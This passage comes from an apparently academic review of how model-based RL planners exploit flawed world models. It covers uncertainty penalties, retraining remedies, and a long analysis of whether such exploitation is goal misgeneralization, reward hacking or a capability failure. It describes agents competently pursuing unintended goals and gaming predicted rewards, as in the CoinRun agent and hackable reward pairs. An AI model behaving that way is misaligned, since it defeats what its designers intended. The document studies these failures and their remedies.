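The formula comes from a lower bound on the true return. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the model misplaces at most $u(s,a)$ of the probability at each step. The real next state may be worth less than the predicted one, by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. One step can therefore inflate the predicted return by at most $\lambda u(s,a)$, with $\lambda=\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Subtracting this amount at every step gives a penalised return that is never higher than the true one.

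It follows that the policy $\tilde\pi$ with the highest penalised return satisfies

$$J_r(\pi^*_r)-J_r(\tilde\pi)\;\le\;\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\bar u(\pi^*_r),$$

where $\bar u(\pi)$ is the average of $u$ along the path that the model predicts for $\pi$. The bound by Rigter and colleagues had the same factor in front of two errors, one for the best policy and one for the chosen policy. The penalty removes the error of the chosen policy, which is the one that exploitation makes large. The model's uncertainty about the best policy for the new reward remains. With $\gamma=0.9$, the highest possible return is 10. If $\bar u(\pi^*_r)$ is 0.001, the loss is at most 0.18, but if it is 0.05, the bound is 9.

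The estimate $u$ concerns only the transitions, so an engineer can keep it when the reward changes. But $\lambda$ must scale with the reward, so a reward with values up to 10 needs a $\lambda$ ten times as large as a reward with values up to 1. For rewards of at most 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, the guarantee requires a $\lambda$ of 99, so a step on which the model may misplace 1% of the probability has 0.99 subtracted from its reward. A smaller $\lambda$ rules out fewer plans, but the guarantee no longer holds.

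*MOReL* (2020) instead uses a hard cut-off. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* explains that it counts a state and action as unknown if the networks' predictions differ by more than a threshold. In the modified model, an unknown step brings a large negative reward and leads to a state called HALT, which the agent cannot leave. Known steps keep their usual reward. Yu and colleagues note that a gradual penalty lets the agent take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states, whereas HALT ends the attempt. Both methods assume that the reward function is known, according to *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023). This assumption holds when an engineer writes each new reward as a formula.

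Yu and colleagues tested MOPO on two simulated control tasks with data collected for a different task, and it did better than standard model-based methods and earlier model-free ones. A moderate penalty can thus allow useful behaviour outside the data. The approach is still in use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* presents $r-\lambda u$ as the generic form for learning from fixed data, and *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies it to real robots.

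### Networks that agree on a wrong answer

The guarantee holds only if $u$ is at least as large as the true error everywhere. Nobody can check this without knowing the true transitions, so engineers use an estimate of the error. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that MOPO relies on heuristics computed from its ensemble. The original MOPO used the variance the networks predict, so it also penalises plans that depend on truly random events. Later versions mostly measure disagreement between the networks, as Plan2Explore does.

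Disagreement between the networks doesn't reveal errors they all share. Lutter and colleagues planned with ensembles of five networks, and their planner still produced plans that passed the ball through the cup. On the Wall task, where all the predictors learned from the same wrong labels, penalising their disagreement helped less than the round-trip check. The search makes this worse because, among badly predicted plans, it favours those for which $u$ is too low.

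The spread of a single model's predictions can be just as misleading. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) drew eight predictions for each of 64 held-out recordings of a humanoid robot. The ratio of spread to error was 0.275 for a small Dreamer-type model and 0.665 for a much larger video model. The small model's predictions were far more similar to one another than to the recordings. Policies trained only in the small model failed every attempt on three real-robot tasks.

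### A failure that a perfect model would not cure

Penalties may also help for a different reason from the one their designers give. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) replaced the learned world model with the true dynamics and changed nothing else in the training. With no model error, all the uncertainty penalties became zero. Training failed on most of the tasks, even though performance should have been at its best.

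The proposed explanation is the way these methods train a value function. To keep prediction errors from adding up, the agent follows the model for only a few steps at a time, starting from recorded states. It can reach some states only at the last step.

For example, suppose the cart's records never show it to the right of 0 or moving right, and each predicted run lasts two steps. The cart can reach +3 at two metres per second after two pushes to the right, but not after one. Training uses the estimated value of that last state as a target for the state before it, but never updates the estimate itself, because the run ends there. If the initial estimate is too high, it stays too high and raises the estimates for earlier states, so the policy learns to head for the overrated state.

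Sims and colleagues call these *edge-of-reach* states. In their main example, the value estimates grew exponentially, although the rewards in the predicted runs stayed below 10 and were no higher than the true ones. The predicted rewards would have had to be around 100 million to explain such values. In a simple test environment, correcting the values of only the edge-of-reach states solved the problem. Sims and colleagues conclude that the penalties had mainly been compensating for these states, not for model error. Instead of using such penalties, their method, RAVL, makes the value estimates more pessimistic, and it still works when the model is perfect.

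This objection matters when an engineer changes the reward and then trains a new value function on short runs inside a frozen world model. The value estimates could be far too high even if every prediction of the world model were correct. Where a simulator exists, repeating the training with the true dynamics would distinguish overestimates caused by model errors from those caused by training the value function. The objection does not affect planners such as PlaNet and LeWM, which have no value function.

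### Charging for unfamiliar states

Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, measure unfamiliarity with a separate network. This is a variational autoencoder, which compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. They train it on latent states from the same images that the world model learned from, so it should reconstruct familiar states well and unfamiliar ones badly. A CEM planner with a model like DINO-WM then minimises

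$$\mathrm{MSE}(\hat z_{T+1},z_g)+w\sum_{t=2}^{T+1}\mathrm{MSE}(y_t,\hat z_t),$$

where MSE is the mean squared error, $z_g$ is the goal, $y_t$ is the reconstruction of the predicted state $\hat z_t$, and $w$ is a weight.

They tested this on a simulated arm that moved a pile of particles, a rope or a cloth. All the training data came from random actions, and they kept the datasets small so that the world model would be imperfect. The table gives the average distance between the final arrangement and the goal, so lower is better.

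| Task | No penalty | $w=0.125$ | $w=0.25$ | $w=0.375$ | $w=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles | 0.391 | 0.422 | 0.362 | 0.366 | 0.388 |
| Rope | 1.394 | 1.014 | 1.146 | 1.168 | 1.297 |
| Cloth | 9.228 | 7.401 | 5.372 | 8.246 | 6.109 |

With the best weight for each task, the distance fell by 7%, 27% and 42%. These figures probably overstate the improvement, because the best weights were chosen using the same scores, each averaged over only five scenes. The cloth results rise and fall irregularly as the weight increases. Jing and Boularias suggest that a large weight can outweigh the goal.

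The detector does not depend on the goal, so it can be reused when the goal image changes, although the best weight may change. Unlike the denoiser of Boney and colleagues, it takes only states as input, not actions, so it can miss adversarial plans in the same way as the other scores based on predicted states. It may have helped here because the small datasets caused more strange-looking predictions. Jing and Boularias acknowledge that the detector biases the planner against unseen states, including harmless ones.

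### What caution costs

Every method that penalizes plans for leaving the data has this bias. Suppose the cart's records contain only runs to the left mark and some standing still. An engineer changes the reward to $r_{\text{right}}$ and subtracts a penalty $c$ for each step that is not in the records. The best plan for the right mark has a predicted return of −3, but none of its three steps is in the records, so it scores $-3-3c$. Standing still scores −6 and incurs no penalty. If $c$ is greater than 1, the planner keeps the cart still. With a hard cut-off like MOReL's and a large enough penalty, the cart never moves right.

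This caution is a mistake if the track is complete and level, because a push then has the same effect everywhere, but the same caution saves the cart if a piece of rail is missing near +1. The records are identical in the two cases, so no penalty computed from them alone can be right in both.

The penalty affects some goals more than others. The best plan for the left mark uses only recorded steps, so it loses nothing. Under the new reward, the planner loses more as the goal moves farther from the recorded data. The penalty therefore reduces exploitation by narrowing the range of goals the planner will pursue. Which goals it rules out depends on the old goals, because they shaped the data. Collecting exploratory data widens the range again.

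Near people, it is usually better for a robot to fail by standing still than by carrying out a plan based on a false prediction. But an engineer can't conclude from the robot standing still that the world model cannot support the new goal.

### Retraining on the planner's mistakes

The alternative is to correct the model. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of doing this with DINO-WM. They first compared the predicted and true distances to the goal for plans in a maze. The true distance increasingly exceeded the predicted one as a gradient-based planner searched, but hardly did so with CEM.

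*Online world modelling* trains the model on what the planner does:

1. The gradient-based planner looks for actions that lead from the start of an expert trajectory to its end.
2. A simulator executes these actions and records the states they actually produce.
3. The world model trains on the new records, and the process repeats.

*Adversarial world modelling* needs no simulator. For each recorded transition, it looks for small changes to the latent state and the action that most increase the prediction error. It then trains the model to predict the recorded next state despite these changes:

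$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb E\Big[\max_{\delta_z,\,\delta_a}\lVert \hat f_\theta(z_t+\delta_z,\,a_t+\delta_a)-z_{t+1}\rVert^2\Big].$$

The training limits the size of $\delta_z$ and $\delta_a$. The table shows success rates in percent, all with replanning.

| Task | Gradient planner, original model | After online training | After adversarial training | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
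| Maze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Wall | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| Two-jointed arm | 42 | – | 76 | 66 |

Training on the planner's own plans helped only in the maze, and it did not reduce the difference between predicted and true distances. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that missing data may not be the underlying cause. Adversarial training did reduce the difference, and it made the predicted cost vary more smoothly with the actions, which left fewer poor local minima where a gradient search could get stuck. Gradient planning then took about a tenth as long as CEM.

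A drawback of adversarial training is that it teaches the model to predict the same next state after slightly different actions. This may explain why larger changes could make planning worse. The training doesn't use a goal, so it only has to be done once for all later goals. But all its examples are small variations on recorded transitions, so the model learns nothing from them about states far from the recorded ones.

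Amigo and colleagues ran exploits on a real robot, a Unitree G1 humanoid that had to grasp a box by its handle and lift it. They trained a video world model on 16.5 hours of the robot's unstructured play, then trained a policy inside it. In some of the model's predictions, the hand moved into a lifting pose and the box jumped into its grasp. In others, the hand stayed at a distance and the box moved towards it.

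They ran these policies on the robot, recorded what happened, and trained the world model further on all the data collected so far. Seven rounds added 4.4 hours of data. In the examples they show, the retrained model no longer predicts that the box will jump or move without contact. The final policy lifted the real box in 8 of 10 attempts, compared with 7 of 10 for a policy trained by imitation.

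The study does not report how well a policy from the original model would have done on the real robot, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Each round also started with a new reward predictor, which may account for part of the improvement. The result need not conflict with the failure of online world modelling, because a separate small model supplied the gradients in the G1 study, so the policy could not follow the large model's gradient to its finest errors.

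Retraining still allows unfamiliar goals, but it corrects the model's errors only in the situations where one reward leads the planner. All seven rounds on the G1 used the same task. Retraining should lower the gap $G(r)$ from the proposed clean test for that task's reward, but it helps with another reward only where the resulting plans would meet the same errors. For example, a model that no longer predicts that the box will move without contact should also be better for pushing the box. It may be no better for opening a drawer, and the robot could have to fail at that new task to provide the data for correcting the model.

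Amigo and colleagues also used a method that does not rely on a reward. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset moved through the world model and looked for situations that it predicted badly. The team then collected more real data in those situations.

### Judging predicted outcomes

In some settings, such as driving close to an accident, running a faulty plan to see what happens is too dangerous. RENEW, by Bhamidipaty and colleagues, would instead ask a person to compare two predicted sequences and choose the more realistic one. The model is trained as if the probability of choosing sequence $\sigma^0$ over $\sigma^1$ were

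$$P(\sigma^0\succ\sigma^1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell(\sigma^0)-\ell(\sigma^1))}},$$

where $\ell(\sigma)$ is the logarithm of the probability that the world model gives to the sequence. Training therefore makes the chosen sequence more probable under the model.

People comparing predicted paths must be asked which one is more realistic. In a maze, a predicted path that cuts through a wall might reach the goal in 3 steps instead of 7. If asked which path is better for the task, a person might choose the shortcut, and the training would then reinforce the exploit. A person judging realism would reject it. That judgment does not depend on the goal, so the correction remains valid when the reward changes.

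Each comparison carries little information. Starting from an untrained model, Bhamidipaty and colleagues needed about a million comparisons to match training on a thousand recorded transitions. RENEW starts from a trained model and concentrates comparisons on transitions where three networks disagree. In Sokoban, 100,000 comparisons spread uniformly across transitions raised the model's error from 0.038 to 0.043, because training on them worsened predictions that had been correct. With RENEW, the error fell to 0.026.

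A program supplied all these judgements, and people would probably find some errors harder to see. They would notice a box that jumps, but they might miss an agent that moves half as far as it should, which was the error in the Wall model. RENEW also tends to miss errors that its networks agree on.

*HaWMPO* uses a learned judge and lowers the reward instead of repairing the model. The adjusted reward is

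$$\hat R=(1-\alpha H)\,R,$$

where $H$ is the judge's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how unreliable a predicted clip is, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the adjustment. On 50 clips labelled by people, the judge separated unreliable clips from reliable ones with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Image quality alone scored 0.31, so the unreliable clips tended to look better than the reliable ones.

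On LIBERO, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks, the average success rate rose from 48.7% to 63.7%. The same training without the judge reached 60.9%, so most of the gain came from training inside the world model rather than from the judge. On a real G1 robot, the policy succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts, compared with 29 for a similar method without the judge and 27 for the original policy.

The best $\alpha$ may depend on the task. A value of 0.3 worked best on two groups of LIBERO tasks and a value of 1 on the third, where 0.3 was slightly worse than no adjustment. The formula also fails for negative rewards. If $R=-10$, $H=1$ and $\alpha=0.3$, the adjusted reward rises to −7, so the agent would favour unreliable clips. Subtracting a penalty, as MOPO does, avoids this problem.

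*STRESSDREAM* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) searches for particular failures instead of penalising everything unfamiliar. The video models it uses turn random noise into a prediction, so different noise can produce different outcomes for the same action. STRESSDREAM adjusts the noise until a vision-language model detects an event described in words, such as coffee beans spilling. It keeps the noise statistically similar to ordinary random noise so the video remains plausible. A planner can then avoid actions for which the search finds a failure.

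This method raised the share of failures detected from 54% to 94%, and the success rate of a robot policy from 39% to 71%. A user can describe a different failure for each new goal, and the method does not penalise a goal merely for being unfamiliar. But it searches only among outcomes plausible under the world model. If the model assigns almost no probability to a spill, the search is unlikely to find one, even if the real robot would spill every time.

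## Is exploitation under a new reward a failure of goals or of capabilities?

Most remedies for exploitation address it as a prediction failure. They correct the world model or keep the planner close to the model's training data, without changing the reward. But a planner that exploits its model is searching well, and it takes the robot somewhere the engineer did not want it to go. AI safety researchers call it *goal misgeneralization* when a system competently pursues the wrong goal in new conditions. Whether exploitation counts as goal misgeneralization affects what an engineer should repair, because a better world model cannot correct a wrong goal and may help the system pursue it.

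### Two definitions of goal misgeneralization

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, and they generally ignored the coin. The agents had kept their skills, but their behaviour now fit the goal "move right" better than "get the coin".

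Their definition compares two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the record of what a system did. Either the trajectory came from an *agent*, which acts to obtain some reward $R$, or it came from a *device*, which follows some fixed rule $d$ without aiming at anything:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

The weights $\eta$ represent how plausible each reward and each rule is in advance. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it gets little of the intended reward in the new environment and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average.

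Langosco and colleagues calculated both quantities in a small grid. One policy kept walking to the square where the goal had been during training, and its probability of being an agent was 0.9999. Another had memorised a single route and moved at random everywhere else. Its probability was 0.07, so its failure counts as one of capability. They acknowledge that plausible weights are hard to choose and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

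Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, give a definition without these probabilities, and one that applies outside reinforcement learning. They call a system *capable* of a task if someone can quickly tune it to do the task well, compared with teaching it from scratch. Its behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if it does the corresponding task well without any tuning. Goal misgeneralization then requires all of the following in the new conditions:

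- The system is capable of what the intended goal needs.
- Its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal.
- Its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

The definition by Langosco and colleagues does not require the system to be capable of the intended goal. If the system lacks that capability, Shah and colleagues would call the failure a capability generalization failure. They also look for examples in which the other goal is a non-trivial task that the system does almost optimally.

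One of their examples shows both kinds of failure in the same agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the experimenters replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and collected penalties. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map.

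### Applying the definitions to a planner

Neither paper considers a planner with a false world model, so applying their definitions to one is an inference. The closest case is a flight-booking assistant that Shah and colleagues describe in an appendix. The assistant weights a flight's cost, its number of stops and whether it leaves at night, and books the flight with the highest weighted sum. It learns the weights from a customer's past bookings. Her true weights are −1, −5 and −3, but weights of 1, −5 and 2 also fit those bookings. An assistant that learns the second set books her an expensive night flight.

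Shah and colleagues count changing this assistant's weights directly as quick tuning, so it is capable of booking the most expensive flight. It is not capable of booking the itinerary with the fewest daytime flights, because it has no feature for that. Swapping a planner's reward is the same kind of tuning, but when the engineer writes the reward, the planner cannot learn the wrong weights. If an assistant with the correct weights misread the departure times, it would book a night flight while still penalising night flights, and the error would be in its model of the flights.

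The definitions can still give different classifications of a planner that exploits its model. Such a planner has a low true return. If it steers a robot smoothly to the wrong place, a reward for being in that place explains the trajectory well, so the planner could meet both conditions set by Langosco and colleagues.

Under Shah and colleagues' definition, the answer depends partly on what counts as quick tuning. On the Wall task, CEM had usually found a working plan at some point in its search, and fine-tuning the model on corrected labels made most of its final plans succeed. If that fine-tuning counts as quick, the planner was already capable of the intended task. Whether it misgeneralized a goal then depends on whether its behaviour served some other goal.

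### The argument for a capability failure

The following argument is a reconstruction, since no single source states it in full.

1. The engineer's reward ranks real outcomes correctly.
2. The planner applies that reward, unaltered, to the outcomes it predicts.
3. The chosen plan fails because its predicted outcome is false. With true predictions, the same search and the same reward would have led to a good plan.
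4. A failure that true predictions would remove is a failure of capability.

Langosco and colleagues support the last premise, writing that capabilities roughly correspond to understanding the environment's dynamics and goals to understanding its reward function. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann use a model-based planner to explain the distinction in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022). They expect a better transition model to reduce capability failures.

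Each premise can fail in some systems. A learned reward may rank real outcomes wrongly, so premise 1 is safe only for some rewards written as formulas. Premise 2 is less clear when the model predicts an impossible state, as in Talvitie's game, because a correct reward function does not determine what such a state is worth. Premise 3 is an empirical claim about a particular failure. In the experiments by Sims and colleagues, training failed even with the true dynamics because the method had overestimated the value of certain states.

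Premise 4 depends on what "capability" means. As Shah and colleagues use the word, a system can have a capability that it does not show until someone tunes it. A false prediction that an engineer can correct with a little data therefore need not count as a missing capability.

### The argument for a goal failure

The opposite conclusion follows from a different description of the same planner.

1. The planner maximises predicted return, $\hat J$, and has no access to true return, $J$.
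2. It does this competently.
3. The plans that maximise $\hat J$ are not the ones that maximise $J$.
4. A system that competently maximises something other than what its designer intended has the wrong goal.

Good evidence supports the second premise. On the Wall, cube and Two-Room tasks, Tian and colleagues found that a longer search lowered the predicted cost by a factor of 30 to 200. If the planner's goal were to find a future with a low predicted cost, it would be very successful.

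A proof in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives this view some formal support. Let $F^\pi(s,a)$ be the discounted number of times that policy $\pi$ is expected to take action $a$ in state $s$ in the real environment. The true return of $\pi$ under a reward $R$ is the sum of $R(s,a)F^\pi(s,a)$ over all states and actions. Suppose that $\pi$ is truly better than $\pi'$, but the world model ranks $\pi'$ higher. Now define a new reward as the difference in visits,

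$$R'(s,a)=F^{\pi'}(s,a)-F^{\pi}(s,a).$$

Under this reward and the true transitions,

$$J_{R'}(\pi')-J_{R'}(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\big(F^{\pi'}(s,a)-F^{\pi}(s,a)\big)^2>0 .$$

The original reward ranks $\pi$ above $\pi'$ in the real environment, and $R'$ ranks them the other way round. A pair of rewards that disagree like this is *hackable*. A planner with the right reward and false predictions can also be described as one with true predictions and the wrong reward.

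The construction does not show that the planner's goal is to maximise $R'$. In the earlier example with two actions and a bonus for $a$, the true probability of reaching the good state is 0.5 with $a$ and 0.7 with $b$. The model overrates $a$, and with the bonus it ranks $a$ above $b$, although $b$ is truly better. If we ignore discounting and count one visit to the state reached, $R'$ gives +1 for choosing $a$, −1 for choosing $b$, −0.2 for reaching the good state and +0.2 for missing it. Under $R'$, $a$ earns 1 and $b$ earns −1.08, which reproduces the model's ranking. But $R'$ penalises reaching the good state, while the planner's own reward is positive for reaching it.

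The proof is also too weak to support the goal-failure argument. It covers only one pair of policies and does not guarantee that $R'$ will reproduce the model's ranking of any others. It also uses the false model only to pick out that pair. The same formula works for any two policies when one is truly better than the other, so it would also supply a "goal" for a robot that falls over because a motor has broken. Neither objection comes from the paper, which presents the result as a link between two formal definitions and does not use it to decide what a planner's goal is.

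An engineer could reproduce the model's whole ranking with a stranger reward, one that gives each action sequence the return the false model predicts for it. A planner with perfect predictions and this reward would choose exactly the same plans. But nobody could specify this reward without including the false model, and it would change whenever someone corrected the model, even if the engineer's instructions stayed the same. Premise 4 therefore seems too broad. Both definitions of goal misgeneralization require competent behaviour in the real environment, and a high predicted return is not evidence of that.

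The converse of the paper's result is false. Suppose one reward gives 1 for taking action $a_1$ in any state, another gives 1 for taking $a_2$ in any state, and a planner has to choose between a policy that always takes $a_1$ and one that always takes $a_2$. The two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders, so they form a hackable pair. But changing the transition model does not change either policy's return, because neither the rewards nor the policies depend on the state. No false prediction could therefore lead a planner with the $a_1$ reward to prefer the policy that always takes $a_2$. This shows that a wrong reward cannot always be restated as a wrong world model, which is a reason to distinguish failures of goals from failures of prediction.

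### The argument that behaviour cannot decide

An observer who sees only a system's behavior may be unable to tell a failure of goals from a failure of capabilities. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves this for attempts to infer what people want from how they act. The paper uses "planner" in a wider sense, for everything that turns a reward into a policy, including any biases and false beliefs. For every policy and every reward, some planner in this sense turns the reward into the policy, for instance one that ignores the reward and always produces that policy.

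Watching the system in more environments does not remove the problem, because the proof already assumes complete knowledge of the policy. Preferring simple explanations does not remove it either. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that some of the simplest explanations are absurd, such as a reward of 1 for whatever the person happens to do. They also show that every explanation has a counterpart of similar complexity, in which the reward has the opposite sign and the planner minimizes reward instead of maximizing it.

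The cart from the earlier examples shows that a planner with a false belief can act just like one with a different goal. Suppose the engineer rewards stopping at +2, but the model predicts that a push changes the velocity by two metres per second instead of one. The cart starts at rest at 0 and executes its three-step plan without replanning. The best plan in the model is to push right, push left and then do nothing, which the model predicts will leave the cart at +2. The real cart stops at +1. A planner with a correct model and a reward for stopping at +1 would choose the same actions.

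Changing the starting point distinguishes these two explanations. If the cart starts at rest at +2, the planner with the false model leaves it there, while the planner whose goal is +1 moves it. But the goal could also be to stop halfway between the starting point and +2. A planner with that goal would stop the cart in the same place as the planner with the false model from every standing start, because the false model doubles every distance the cart travels. To reject it, an observer has to assume that engineers do not give carts goals like this. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative* and conclude that they cannot come from observation alone.

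Their result is about systems whose reward and reasoning are both hidden. The engineer of a model-based planner can read the reward and compare the model's predictions with recordings. Swapping the reward also tests whether the planner uses it, since a planner that ignored its reward would behave as before. The explanation that the planner minimises $-R$ does survive every swap, because the plan with the highest $R$ is always the plan with the lowest $-R$. But both explanations describe the same program, and an engineer would repair it the same way under either. The argument from behaviour is therefore much weaker against a planner than against a person or a trained policy network.

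### Three tests

An engineer who can inspect the system's internals could use three tests to classify a failure. The tests are a proposal, not an established procedure, although each is partly based on the work above.

The *true-dynamics test* replaces the learned world model with the real environment or an accurate simulator, and keeps the reward and the search the same. If the failure disappears, the world model's false predictions caused it. If the failure remains, the cause is the reward, the search or a learned value function.

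The *written-reward test* applies the reward, as written, to what really happened. If an outcome the engineer dislikes scores high, the reward is wrong. If it scores low, the system did badly by the reward it was given. A low score does not rule out goal misgeneralization, because systems that misgeneralize a goal also score poorly on the reward they were trained with, as Langosco and colleagues note.

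The *many-starts test* checks whether the agent's behaviour serves one alternative goal from many starting points. It follows the definition in the paper *CoinRun* (2023), which requires the agent to act to maximise the same alternative reward in both the training and the test environments. Experimenters should name the alternative goal after a few runs and then check it on new ones. Otherwise they can always invent a goal that fits, such as the halfway point for the cart.

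The table applies the tests to four cases. Experiments have covered only some of its entries, and the rest are inferences.

| Case | Does the failure disappear with true dynamics? | Score of the real outcome under the written reward | One alternative goal from many starts? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid that floats in its plans | Probably | Low | None apparent | Capability failure |
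| Wall plan that ends on the wrong side | Probably | Low | Probably not | Capability failure |
| Latent distance that ignores a misplaced object | No | High | Yes | Wrong reward |
| Policy that keeps a habit from a flawed model | Not without retraining | Low | Depends on the habit | Goal misgeneralization if the habit is coherent |

### The floating humanoid

Lutter and colleagues tuned their search on the true simulator, but the same search failed to make the humanoid stand with any learned model. The real outcome scored badly under the reward for standing, and a body that cannot stay up does not seem to be doing any other task well. This indicates a capability failure.

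The repair is a better model, for example one trained on more data about falls and contact with the ground. An engineer could instead add a penalty for having both feet off the floor. This would remove the floating plans, but it would not show that the original reward was wrong. No real humanoid can float, so the original reward had not scored any outcome that could occur incorrectly. The penalty would correct for one error in one model, and the search might then find another.

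### The Wall plan on the wrong side

In one example from Tian and colleagues, the plan reached the goal after 10 rounds of search. After 30 rounds, the model still predicted success, but in the simulator the agent ended up on the wrong side of the wall.

The paper's measure of true cost is in effect the written-reward test. True cost rose in the later rounds of the search, so the planner was getting worse under the written reward itself. The main comparison did not include planning with the true dynamics, but planning with the corrected-label model comes close to that test, and most of the failures disappeared when the planner used that model.

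The many-starts test would probably not find an alternative goal. The faulty model predicted movements of half their true size, so the agent should tend to overshoot its target by an amount that depends on its distance from the target. No fixed place would then be its goal. The natural repair is to correct the labels. If nobody knows what is wrong with the data, the round-trip check is a reasonable second choice because it requires no change to the model.

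### The misplaced object

Suppose a planner receives a goal image of a cup on a shelf with the robot's arm beside it, and distance in latent space depends strongly on the arm and hardly at all on the cup. The planner moves the arm into position and leaves the cup on the table. It would do the same with the true dynamics, because the real final image is close to the goal image in latent space and the written reward therefore gives it a high score. From any starting point, the planner's behaviour serves the goal of putting the arm where the image shows it.

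The planner has therefore pursued a wrong goal competently, and its predictions may all have been correct. Whether to call this goal misgeneralization depends on what counts as the instruction. If the instruction is the distance function, it was faulty, and Shah and colleagues would class the failure as *specification gaming*. If the instruction is the picture, the user asked for the right thing and the learned encoder interpreted it wrongly, much as the booking assistant learned the wrong weights from correct examples. The comparison is imperfect because the encoder never had examples of what users want.

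Whether this is called a failure of goals or of capabilities, the engineer has to change the encoder or the distance function, and better predictions would not help. Ngo and colleagues warn that if a planner's reward model is systematically biased, improving its transition model could increase goal misgeneralization, because the planner would pursue the wrong goal more competently. Here, a planner with a more accurate model would get the arm into position more reliably, but the cup would still be on the table.

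This case is hypothetical, and latent distance does not always fail this way. It was a good measure of success on the Meta-World tasks that Jia and colleagues tested.

### The policy that keeps its habit

A planner uses its world model every time it acts, so correcting the model changes its next plan. A policy trained inside the model no longer uses it after training. Suppose a policy is trained to lift a box in a model where the box jumps into the robot's hand, and it learns to move the hand into a lifting pose without grasping anything. If the engineer later corrects the model but does not retrain the policy, the robot will keep making the same movement, even though no part of the system now predicts that the box will jump.

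Here the true-dynamics test also requires retraining the policy. Replacing the model alone changes nothing, which could lead an engineer to blame the reward. If retraining in the corrected model with the same reward solves the problem, the original cause was a false prediction.

The policy's current behaviour is harder to classify. If the hand moves to a lifting pose beside the box wherever the box stands, the behaviour serves a recognisable goal, and Langosco and colleagues' definition would probably count it as goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues would also require that a little tuning could teach the policy to grasp and lift. If the arm jams or moves erratically when the box is in a new place, the behaviour is a capability failure. The definition in *CoinRun* fits the first case well, with the flawed model as the training environment and the real world as the test environment.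 Inside the model, making the lifting movement earns the same reward as lifting the box, but in reality it does not.

On this account, a false prediction can turn into a wrong goal when training stores its consequences in a policy. This is an inference that no experiment cited here has tested directly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* makes the related suggestion that CoinRun-type failures can be viewed as exploitation of a training-time model of the conditions the agent will later work in.

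The nearest experimental evidence is a further test by Langosco and colleagues. Their CoinRun agent had an *actor*, which chose its movements, and a *critic*, which estimated the value of each situation and had guided the actor's training. The critic gave its highest values to situations in which the character stood at the wall at the end of the level. When the experimenters made that wall permeable, the character went straight through and kept moving right, away from the highest-valued position, in all 114 runs in which it reached the wall. A trained policy can thus keep a behavior that the critic's values no longer support. But this agent had learned in the game itself, not in a flawed model of it, and nobody had corrected its critic.

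To repair such a habit, the engineer has to retrain the policy, preferably in situations where the habit and the intended goal lead to different behaviour. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of it. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position only within the last fifth of each level, and their agent could then collect coins anywhere. For the robot, the equivalent would be training in a corrected model with the box in many positions and a reward that depends on the box leaving the table.

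### How dangerous each kind of failure is

Langosco and colleagues consider goal misgeneralization potentially more dangerous than capability failure, because a system that capably pursues a wrong goal can reach arbitrarily bad states. They see the risks of capability failure as limited to accidents caused by incompetence. The agent with the spheres fits their description of goal misgeneralization. It incurred large penalties by following the misleading partner, whereas doing nothing or acting at random would usually have earned 0 or 1.

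A planner that exploits errors in its world model can do worse than one that chooses at random. This happened in the earlier example with a few badly overrated plans, once the search was long enough, and with the Doom controllers that scored best in their model. A planner remains competent wherever its model is accurate, and it can use that competence to reach the states where the model is wrong. An engineer who traces a failure to the world model therefore knows what to repair, but has no reason to expect the next failure to be mild.
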